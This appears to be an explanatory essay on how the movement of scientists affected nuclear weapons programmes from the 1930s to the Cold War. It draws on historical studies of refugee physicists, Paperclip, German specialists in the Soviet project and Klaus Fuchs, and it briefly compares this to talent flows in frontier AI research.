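# Brain drain in nuclear and AI research: how the movement of scientists affects national security and safety

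## What a country gains or loses when a scientist moves

Brain drain is a lasting net loss of skilled people from a country, an institution or a field. Most discussion of it concerns doctors, engineers and the taxes they would have paid. In weapons research, and now in artificial intelligence (AI), it also affects national security, because a scientist who changes countries can bring skills that help build a bomb or a leading AI model. Governments have competed for these scientists since the 1930s, when physicists began to flee Nazi Germany. Governments have recruited them, captured them, paid them to stay at home and sometimes forbidden them to leave.

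A country that sends students abroad and gets most of them back with better training has not suffered brain drain, because it has no lasting net loss. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that sending students abroad and getting them back was the usual route to a nuclear weapon. States that built one, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Many sent their first generation of nuclear scientists to foreign laboratories and then brought them home.

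A scientist's move can have four effects. The country of departure loses the scientist's work and the students they would have taught. The country of arrival gains some of that work and teaching. The scientist's knowledge also reaches others through colleagues, publications or spies. Finally, governments revise their views of what a rival can do, how fast it is progressing, and whether a technology is possible at all. The career of the physicist Klaus Fuchs shows all four. Fuchs left Germany as a refugee and became a bomb physicist for Britain, which sent him to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb. According to MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, this description and an official American history gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

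A mistaken belief about a rival can still shape what a country does. The United States ran its wartime nuclear programme on the assumption that it was racing Germany, but as Dennis (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, only the United States was racing.

One country's gain may not match the other's loss. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery (2025) uses "absorption capacity" to mean the money, industry and organisation a country needs before it can use what it gets from abroad. Libya, which bought nuclear equipment from a Pakistani-led network, had little absorption capacity. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run a complete weapons plant if the country had received one.

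### What people know and cannot write down

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store and send as text, drawings, code or data. Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn through practice and personal contact. Nobody has fully written it down, and perhaps nobody could. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, and the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied it to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

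There was already some evidence from laboratory science that skill travels with people. Early builders of cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, could read the published papers of the Berkeley group that invented them, but Dennis reports that they often failed until they had a Berkeley student on hand. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, similarly found that none of the laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser succeeded from written sources alone. In Iran, engineers could not work out why so many of their centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) were tearing themselves apart. According to Carrigan, technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the rotors. Anyone from a working plant could have told them to wear gloves, but they lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding out for themselves.

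MacKenzie and Spinardi began with wartime Los Alamos. By 1943 the physics of the bomb was reasonably well understood, and some physicists thought the rest would be easy once the nuclear material arrived. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unforeseen work was engineering, and MacKenzie and Spinardi take the size of the underestimate as a sign of how much the equations did not cover.

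Researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics, but they still counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. They said they relied on judgement to fill the gap. One designer had tried to set it all out in a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimate put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, so a few departures could matter a good deal.

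The spread of the bomb is further evidence that drawings are not enough to build one. If they were, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first, but the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled, some of them approximate, suggest that they were not much quicker.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
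| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The British row in the table suggests that moving people is not enough on its own. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's papers but not Fuchs himself. The Soviet project was faster partly because Stalin gave it the highest priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. The times in the table therefore depend on money and urgency as well as skill. They also combine the time needed to design a weapon with the time needed to produce its nuclear material, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say. Of their three kinds of evidence, the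 interviews bear most directly on tacit knowledge, but some designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests and had a motive to stress how much they learned from testing. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known conclusion from this evidence is that the world could "uninvent" the bomb, though with considerable qualifications. Textbook physics would survive, but skills die with the people who hold them unless those people teach others. If the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for, say, two generations, anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them, even with the old drawings. But later generations would know that such weapons can work, which the first builders did not, and could borrow skills from civil nuclear power and other military industries. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not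 rule out a cruder, quicker route that no state has needed to try.

Explicit knowledge can be enough to design a bomb on paper. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no background in weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, as Nautilus has described. They did not have to build it, however, and most of the trouble at Los Alamos and in Britain had come in building the bomb.

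Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, disputes the argument's assumption that a skill stays inside one person until that person passes it on or dies. He argues that people make and remake such knowledge as they work with documents and with each other. Much of the evidence above fits this account fairly well. The Iranian lesson about gloves was tacit only until somebody wrote it down. The British veterans of Los Alamos, who had left their records in America, put together a working manual from memory, which their colleagues then had to turn back into practice. In Dennis's example from biology, the standard method for copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

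If Sims is right, a scientist who moves leaves behind the files, instruments and colleagues that made the skill work. The people who stay still have them, and may rebuild more than the view that knowledge dies with its holders would suggest, though this does not mean that blueprints alone are enough. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) takes a similarly broad view of uninvention, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole complex of materials, institutions and skills.

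### What else a programme needs

A bomb programme needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), a design, the engineering to turn it into a working weapon, and people who can do all of this. Dennis adds money, a test site and institutions that can manage very large construction projects. Producing the material is usually the largest task. The workforce that built America's wartime plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000.

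Nothing can replace fissile material, but several things can partly replace an experienced scientist, including purchased equipment and time. MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 1997, reported that Iraq's nuclear program had up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Western companies were willing to sell them hardware. Iraq still had no weapon by 1991, partly because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but also because the staff could not learn to use the equipment quickly enough. Time is a better substitute than equipment. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If so, a foreign expert saves a country some years of trial and error but is seldom essential.

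A programme in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) needs data, methods, people and compute, the processing power to train and run models. It divides its budget differently from a bomb programme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the American company Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, which puts staff at about 30 percent of the total. At MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese company, the share was about 15 percent over the first nine months of that year.

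A company can acquire methods without a formal transfer. Epoch AI lists three ways this can happen: researchers gossip, they move between laboratories, or a company reconstructs the methods from public information. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success persuades others that the same thing can be done, even if nobody moves.

It is less clear whether compute can substitute for researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A value well above 1 means that firms can easily replace one with the other, while 0 means that they need the two in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for AI companies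 at 2.58 with one model and −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, with another.

Whether computing power can replace AI researchers is disputed, and the answer depends on how compute is measured. Wages took a falling share of AI companies' research spending. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that companies were switching to the cheaper input. But an experiment near the scale of the largest models was getting more expensive, which suggests that companies were spending more on something they could not do without. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the result inconclusive, which seems fair. If compute can replace researchers, a country that loses them can make up much of the loss with chips. If it can't, the country's chips lose much of their use, and a researcher who moves to a country without chips brings it rather little.

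AI models can also do part of the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and a shortage of labour on any task slows the research as a whole. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. This seems to imply that most researchers become easier to replace, while those who can do the remaining tasks may become more valuable for a time. The model is theoretical, and how fast the share shrinks is an open question.

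### What would have happened anyway

Measuring the effect of a scientist's move requires estimating what would have happened without it. If a country hires a foreign physicist and tests a bomb six years later, the physicist's contribution is how much longer the country would have needed without that help, which nobody can observe.

The closest thing to a worked example is the case of A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco to Pakistan. Montgomery argues that Khan may have slowed Pakistan's programme, contrary to the usual account that he sped it up. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine in favour of the stolen design, which was incomplete and came without its designers' reasons for their choices. Kemp estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple designs that countries developed themselves.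 However, that average comes from countries with different industries, and Pakistan might also have taken longer than average to develop a simple design on its own.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Fuchs and Khan are famous because their moves seemed to matter, and few people write books about physicists who emigrated and made no difference. Carrigan's finding about training abroad has a milder form of the same bias, because it starts from states that built weapons or made real progress toward them. A fair test would also count the countries that sent students to the same laboratories and never tried to build a weapon.

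For nuclear weapons, the effect of a scientist's move is probably best measured in time. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. These times are hard to estimate, and MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how many months or years a design takes because that depends so heavily on resources and urgency.

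The data on AI are more recent, though not yet much better. Epoch AI reasoned that companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments of their own, so they should devote more of their research compute to final training runs. The accounts of MiniMax, a Chinese company, fit that pattern, but those of Z.ai, also Chinese, do not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. An AI company could also assign researchers and compute to its teams at random, which no bomb programme ever did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment but concedes that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

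## Refugee physicists and the first atomic bombs, 1933–1945

Government policy drove the brain drain from Nazi Germany. On 7 April 1933, about ten weeks after Hitler came to power, his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which applied to staff at state universities because they counted as civil servants. Article 3 forced out officials who were "not of Aryan descent", and Article 4 forced out those whose politics the Nazis distrusted, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. A person with one Jewish grandparent counted as non-Aryan. President Paul von Hindenburg insisted on exempting officials who had held their posts since before the First World War, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The exemptions ended after Hindenburg's death in August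 1934, according to the museum, or after the Nuremberg race laws of September 1935, according to *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024).

By 1939 about a fifth of German academics had lost their positions. Becker and colleagues traced 1,327 of the 1,370 academics whom the Nazis dismissed as Jewish. By January 1939, 74 percent of them had emigrated, compared with 31 percent of German Jews as a whole. In the 1930s the government did not formally forbid emigration, but it used a "flight tax" to confiscate the property of Jews who left. By October 1941 it no longer let Jews leave. According to Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018), German universities dismissed 15 percent of their physicists, who accounted for 64 percent of citations to German physics.

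Colleagues abroad quickly organised help. In April 1933 the economist William Beveridge founded the Academic Assistance Council in Britain, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford as its first president. It eventually helped more than 2,500 scholars reach Britain, and an American committee rescued more than 300. The refugees' own association discreetly circulated a list of nearly 1,800 scholars, many of whom, especially the younger ones, were still marked "Unpl" (unplaced) in 1936. Physics Today traced where 126 of the 129 physicists on the list first settled. Of these, 36 went to Britain, 30 to the United States, and the rest to Turkey, Palestine, Canada and elsewhere.

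Scholars who left early helped others to follow. Becker and colleagues measured this using the exemptions in the 1933 law, which left some academics with many more colleagues in the first wave of dismissals than others had. Ten more contacts among the early émigrés made an academic about five percentage points more likely to leave by 1939. The contacts also steered people towards the countries where they themselves had settled. Contacts mattered less in the natural sciences than in the humanities, probably because a foreign department could judge a physicist from published papers.

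Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist working in Hamburg, needed help several times. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) recounts that a council grant paid for one year in London, Niels Bohr then gave him a place in Copenhagen, and in 1939 he moved to the University of Birmingham. Rudolf Peierls, a Berliner who had gone abroad on a fellowship, was already there. By 1940 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were in New York, and Hans Bethe was at Cornell University. Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, had left Fascist Italy with his family, travelling to America after the ceremony for his 1938 Nobel Prize, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

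### From a chain reaction to a weapon

Szilard, a Hungarian who had worked in Berlin, was in London in 1933 when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, those two could release four, and so on, with more energy at each step. He knew of no element that would do this until chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. In 1939 he and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, prompted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible.

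Historians usually date the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, to this letter, but the letter had little immediate effect. It described bombs that might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and a post on Oxford University Press's blog says such a vague threat "did not appear urgent". The history page *British Mission* credits the letter only with a basic programme of reactor research.

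Frisch and Peierls made the threat much less vague. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or variant, that splits most readily. Most physicists who thought about a bomb in 1939 assumed that it would need a material to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. In early 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235 without such a material. A piece smaller than the critical mass loses neutrons through its surface faster than fission replaces them. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass a few months earlier without putting in any numbers. Using rough values, the two men calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

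Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams, but the modern figure is about 46 kilograms. They had overestimated the isotope's cross section, which is the size of the target its nucleus presents to a neutron. They therefore underestimated how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and the critical radius is proportional to that distance. Because mass varies with the cube of the radius, a radius a little over four times too small gives a mass about 77 times too small. Their reasoning was otherwise correct, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls it "fundamentally sound". The error probably helped their case, since 600 grams of a rare isotope sounds much easier to make than 46 kilograms.

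Frisch and Peierls wrote up the result for the British government in March 1940 because they feared that German scientists were thinking along the same lines. Their memorandum put the bomb's force at 1,000 tons of dynamite and explained that it could be set off by bringing two pieces of uranium together, as was later done in the Hiroshima bomb. They also argued that the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of using another.

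The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to study whether a bomb was feasible. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, so the chairman took them on as consultants. In July 1941 the committee estimated a critical mass of ten kilograms and a bomb in about two years, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. A draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, a few days after he had read a disappointing report from the US National Academy of Sciences. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, part of a US government history, calls the committee's report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible.

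American physicists were in contact with MAUD from late 1940, yet the main American committee was still describing a bomb with slow neutrons in May 1941, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). The committee first took up fast neutrons in July, about sixteen months after the memorandum. The Americans would surely have developed a bomb eventually without the refugees. A French team had filed a patent on an atomic explosive in May 1939, and by mid-1941 physicists in California had made plutonium, another bomb material. But the first test took place in July 1945, so even a six-month delay would have left the Allies without a bomb that summer.

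Refugees then took several leading scientific posts in the Manhattan Project. Fermi built the first reactor, which started in Chicago in December 1942. Bethe headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. Peierls arrived with the British scientists after 1943 and led a group that calculated how explosives would compress the plutonium. Klaus Fuchs was one of his colleagues. Frisch worked on instruments and on risky experiments with nearly critical assemblies.

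Few refugees worked on the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Heritage Foundation lists about forty with some connection to it, including wives and children, while the project's workforce peaked at about 125,000. Los Alamos, where the refugees were most prominent, cost $74 million of the project's $2 billion total, and most of the rest went on plants to produce the uranium and plutonium. The refugees contributed ideas and scientific leadership, but the project depended on American industry for almost everything else.

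The refugee physicists also had more reason than most to fear a German bomb. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes Szilard, Einstein, Frisch and Peierls as "worried sick" about it, and suggests that their Jewish and European origins played a large part in this. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German uranium research. If so, the scientists Germany lost in 1933 included some who later persuaded its enemies to arm against it.

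### Measuring the loss and the gain

Szilard and Frisch were exceptional, so generalising from them is risky. Economists have used the dismissals to study many more scientists. The Nazis dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics rather than their department's performance, which makes it more likely that the dismissals caused any later fall in a department's output.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effect of this loss of scientists with that of losing buildings and equipment. German science departments varied widely in how many scientists they lost after 1933 and in how badly Allied bombing later damaged their buildings. A 10 percent loss of scientific staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard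 deviations, and the effect later disappeared.

The loss of the most distinguished scientists was especially damaging, according to a summary on a London School of Economics blog, but the result may not apply today because research now relies much more on expensive equipment. Bomb research already relied on such equipment, so Waldinger's figures are better evidence of what happened to German physics than of whether Germany could have built a weapon.

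The best evidence on how the refugees affected the countries that took them in comes from chemistry. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent after 1933 in the émigrés' research fields. According to a summary for the Cato Institute, the study covers 166 patent classes in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria had been active, and compares the classes in which émigrés worked with those in which only other German chemists did. This comparison controls for any general rise in American interest in German chemistry.

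The chemists who reached America may have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which nobody had chosen with American prospects in mind, and again found a substantial increase. Most of it came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

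When a host country gains 31 percent more patents in certain fields, it benefits from much more than the émigrés' own work. But these émigrés were chemists, whose students and colleagues could read, patent and publish freely. Nobody has done a comparable study of the physicists, whose wartime work was secret and went into a single project.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany kept many important scientists under Hitler, including Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and Otto Hahn, who had led the discovery of fission. It also started nuclear research early. In September 1939, two weeks into the war, the German Army brought leading nuclear physicists together to discuss uranium as a source of power or explosives, and it soon controlled the world's only large heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway. Heavy water is one of the materials that can slow neutrons in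 a reactor. Yet many people have concluded that Hitler lost the bomb by expelling the physicists who could have built it, and the post on the Oxford University Press blog says of Germany that "key scientists had gone".

The German Army lost interest for military reasons. In December 1941, with its advance stuck outside Moscow, it told the uranium institutes that it could justify their work only if the work was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. Later that month it decided to cut its funding and return the project to the Reich Research Council, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. The scientists themselves advised that a bomb was possible in principle but would need large resources and could not be built soon. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* considers it reasonable that the Army then kept the work at laboratory scale. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, came to the same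 view and offered support for a small reactor.

Germany had the money for one very large weapons project. It spent about two billion marks on the V-2 rocket and about ten million on its uranium project. According to Popp and colleagues, Speer started the V-2 project only after he had given up on the bomb. At the 1940 exchange rate, uranium-enrichment plants like the American ones at Oak Ridge would have cost about three billion marks, and they would have been a huge target for bombers. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost less, about half as much as the V-2, but Germany was a long way from having the materials to make plutonium in quantity.

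| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working cyclotrons, 1939 | None | 9 |
| Uranium metal | 13,700 kg made during the whole war | 100,000 kg in one early reactor |
| Heavy water | 1,400 kg in the last reactor experiment | 6,300 kg in the first heavy-water reactor |
| Electricity generated per year | 85 billion kWh (1943) | 270 billion kWh (average, 1943–1945) |

Popp and colleagues, who collected these figures, conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. They think it might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had launched a determined programme by mid-1940, but even then they rate the chance as very low.

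Scientific errors also mattered, though perhaps not the graphite measurement that historians used to stress. In 1940 the physicist Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed many neutrons, so the German Army chose scarce heavy water for its reactors instead. The first American reactors used graphite, and even Heisenberg later assumed Bothe had made a mistake. Popp and colleagues accept more recent work that found Bothe's measurement correct and attributed the high absorption to German graphite containing more impurities than American graphite.

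More seriously, nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Heisenberg discussed the explosive in half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and described something closer to a runaway reactor than to a bomb. The Army's February 1942 review of the whole project did not mention the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Peierls's explanation that the Germans never made a careful estimate of the critical size and so tended to overestimate how large a weapon would have to be.

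How much Heisenberg understood is still in dispute. In August 1945 the British were holding him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording their conversations. When he heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the bomb was atomic because he did not believe the Americans could have tons of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he had once said very little would be enough. Popp and colleagues take the recordings as proof of almost unbelievable ignorance. Walker attributes much of the confusion to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. He had argued earlier, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), that Germany did have a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing.

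Another explanation is that the scientists did not want to succeed. At Farm Hall, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, said that they had all been against it on principle. He said this just after the Allies had succeeded, when it was convenient to believe. Erich Bagge, a younger colleague, called it "absurd" as a claim about the whole group. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) takes a more favourable view, in which Speer's offer of a small reactor spared Heisenberg from having to either work on a bomb or risk his life by refusing. There is some evidence of reluctance. Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring a captured cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany, where it could have produced the first traces of plutonium.

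Neither side in the dispute over Heisenberg's understanding gives much support to the claim that Germany failed to build a bomb because it expelled its physicists. If Walker is right, the scientists who stayed knew enough, and the state decided against the expense. Popp and colleagues think that these scientists lacked the basic theory but were more than capable of working it out. Heisenberg had supervised Peierls's doctorate. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum took two people a few days, and Germany seems to have lacked anyone curious enough to spend that time on the problem.

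Expulsion may still have made a German bomb less likely. With more good theorists in the country, one of them would have been more likely to ask Frisch's question by 1940. But an answer would have given Germany only a slim chance of a plutonium bomb, so the refugees' absence probably reduced an already small chance. It is also hard to say what would have happened if they had stayed, because a German government that left Jewish physicists in their posts would have been very different and might not have started the war. The case that the refugees sped up the Allied bomb is much stronger than the case that their absence prevented a German one.

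The Allies also gained people who knew German physics first-hand. During the war, German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied this literature in Britain, for a time with Fuchs, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. He later wrote that his findings were "on the whole" reassuring. The findings did not slow the Allied project, because no careful intelligence officer could rule out that the papers were a deception. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, read a German paper whose research appeared far behind the Allies' and warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned.

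## Captured, excluded and returning scientists after 1945

After Germany's defeat in May 1945, its rocket engineers and many of its physicists were in Allied-controlled territory, and the Allies competed for them. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, mostly in rockets and aviation. The best known were Wernher von Braun and about 120 colleagues from the team behind the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. American officials wanted to use the specialists' skills and to deny them to the Soviet Union. President Truman's rules excluded committed Nazis, and officials rewrote some specialists' files to evade those rules.

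Von Braun's group designed the US Army's Redstone missile and later the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon. Paperclip surely gave the United States a faster start with large rockets. It is harder to show that Paperclip decided the missile race, because a largely separate team at the aircraft company Convair developed the Atlas, America's first intercontinental missile.

The Soviet Union was looking for rocket technology too. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes the engineer Boris Chertok's search for the V-2. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that he had orders to list machines and not to be sidetracked by "intellectual achievements". Soviet policy soon changed, and before dawn one morning in October 1946, soldiers surrounded the homes of German specialists, most of them rocket engineers, told them to pack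 and put them on trains to the Soviet Union.

### German specialists and the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project sought scientists from the start. In 1945, when its only laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, close to 40 of its scientists toured Germany, some of them dressed as secret police colonels. They recruited Manfred von Ardenne, who ran his own laboratory in Berlin, and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, who reportedly felt that he could not compete with American physicists. Both went fairly willingly. Nikolaus Riehl, a leading expert on making uranium metal, had less choice. Two of the disguised scientists asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and he did not return home for ten years.

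About 400 scientists and technicians joined the atomic group, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). Von Ardenne and Hertz each ran an institute in a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where they worked on separating uranium isotopes. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had wanted von Ardenne to build the bomb. Von Ardenne suggested isotope separation instead, because he thought anyone who built the bomb would never see Germany again.

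Riehl's group probably did the most for the first bomb. At Elektrostal, near Moscow, it made uranium metal for reactors. The metal had to be very pure because traces of boron absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running. In November 1946 the boron rose to nearly 100 times the limit. Investigators blamed a batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl remembered that his old company in Germany had kept its uranium oxide in a shed that once held boric acid, and that Soviet officers had scraped the oxide off the floor along with dirt. If he was right, the explanation was not in any document the Soviet teams had seized.

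The CIA, which had debriefed Germans returning from the Soviet Union, estimated that Riehl's group had sped up the production of uranium metal by six to twelve months. It doubted that any of the Germans had contributed directly to weapon design, although their other work freed Soviet scientists for it. The enrichment work at Sukhumi came too late for the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium, but new filters from the German groups later made it possible to at least double the capacity of an enrichment plant.

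Germany's uranium may have mattered more to the Soviet atomic project than its scientists did. In May 1945 the main Soviet atomic laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. American bombers had attacked the uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, that March to keep it out of Soviet hands, but Soviet search teams still found nearly 100 tons of oxide there, and another 100 tons or more in barrels at a leather tannery. They shipped home about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough for the first loads of the research reactor, which took 46 tons, and the first plutonium reactor, which took 150. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought this uranium had saved the project a year.

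Oleynikov concludes that German resources of all kinds, including instruments and electronic parts, saved the Soviet Union up to five years. This figure seems high. He appears to get it partly by comparing the four years the Soviet Union took with American predictions that it would need ten. But other American forecasts were much more accurate. In 1946 the CIA thought a Soviet bomb might arrive between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

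### What Klaus Fuchs was worth

A joint committee of the US Congress judged Fuchs the most damaging spy in the history of nations, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*. People closer to the Soviet bomb have given much lower estimates of how much spying helped. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb, once said spies had saved one or two years at most. Soviet scientists still had to work everything out, and Soviet industry had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium.

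Soviet leaders made little use of the intelligence during the war. Beria suspected it was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises research by the historian David Holloway. Kurchatov believed the intelligence but could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he passed it on as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and they then did the research. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he wanted.

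Holloway thinks that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two or three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls this a plausible but subjective guess. It also cites the historian Michael Gordin, who suggests that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, although the data did greatly reduce their uncertainty. They had received the plutonium design from both Fuchs and another Los Alamos physicist, Ted Hall, which made it less likely that the design was an American deception.

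| What helped the Soviet programme | Estimated time saved | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium from Germany | 1 year | Kurchatov, as a colleague recalled |
| Riehl's group | 6–12 months, in producing uranium metal | CIA |
| All German resources | Up to 5 years | Oleynikov |
| All atomic espionage | 2–3 years | Holloway |
| All atomic espionage | 1–2 years at most | Flerov |
| All atomic espionage | Possibly none | Gordin |
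| Fuchs alone | 6 months to 2 years | History Today |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because saving time on one part of a programme helps only if the other parts are ready. Fuchs described the bomb in June 1945, but the reactor that produced plutonium for the Soviet version did not start until June 1948. Soviet physicists could have spent those three years working out their own design, which suggests that the design alone saved less time than its fame implies. However, spies also supplied information on reactors and enrichment, some 10,000 pages in all, so their total contribution was larger.

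Estimates of time saved also leave out what Soviet leaders learned about American strength. Thanks to Fuchs, they knew that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. These were far too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, so Stalin could be stubborn in negotiations over Europe.

### How Gernot Zippe carried the centrifuge west

The German specialists eventually went home, and some took Soviet secrets with them. According to the National Security Archive, Britain and the United States ran a programme to identify these people, each of whom they called a "DRAGON", and find out when they would return. The most valuable returnee was probably Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who knew how to build a gas centrifuge.

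A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope gathers near the wall. Jesse Beams, of the University of Virginia, tried to build one for the Manhattan Project, but his machines kept breaking down and the project dropped them in 1944. In 1946 Zippe left a Soviet prisoner-of-war camp to join a group near Sukhumi under the German physicist Max Steenbeck, and took charge of its experiments. Steenbeck first imagined a tube ten metres long, which the group eventually reduced to 25 centimetres. On 1 March 1948 he returned from Moscow with a warning that the work would end unless the group separated some uranium by 1 April, and by 21 March they had two designs working.

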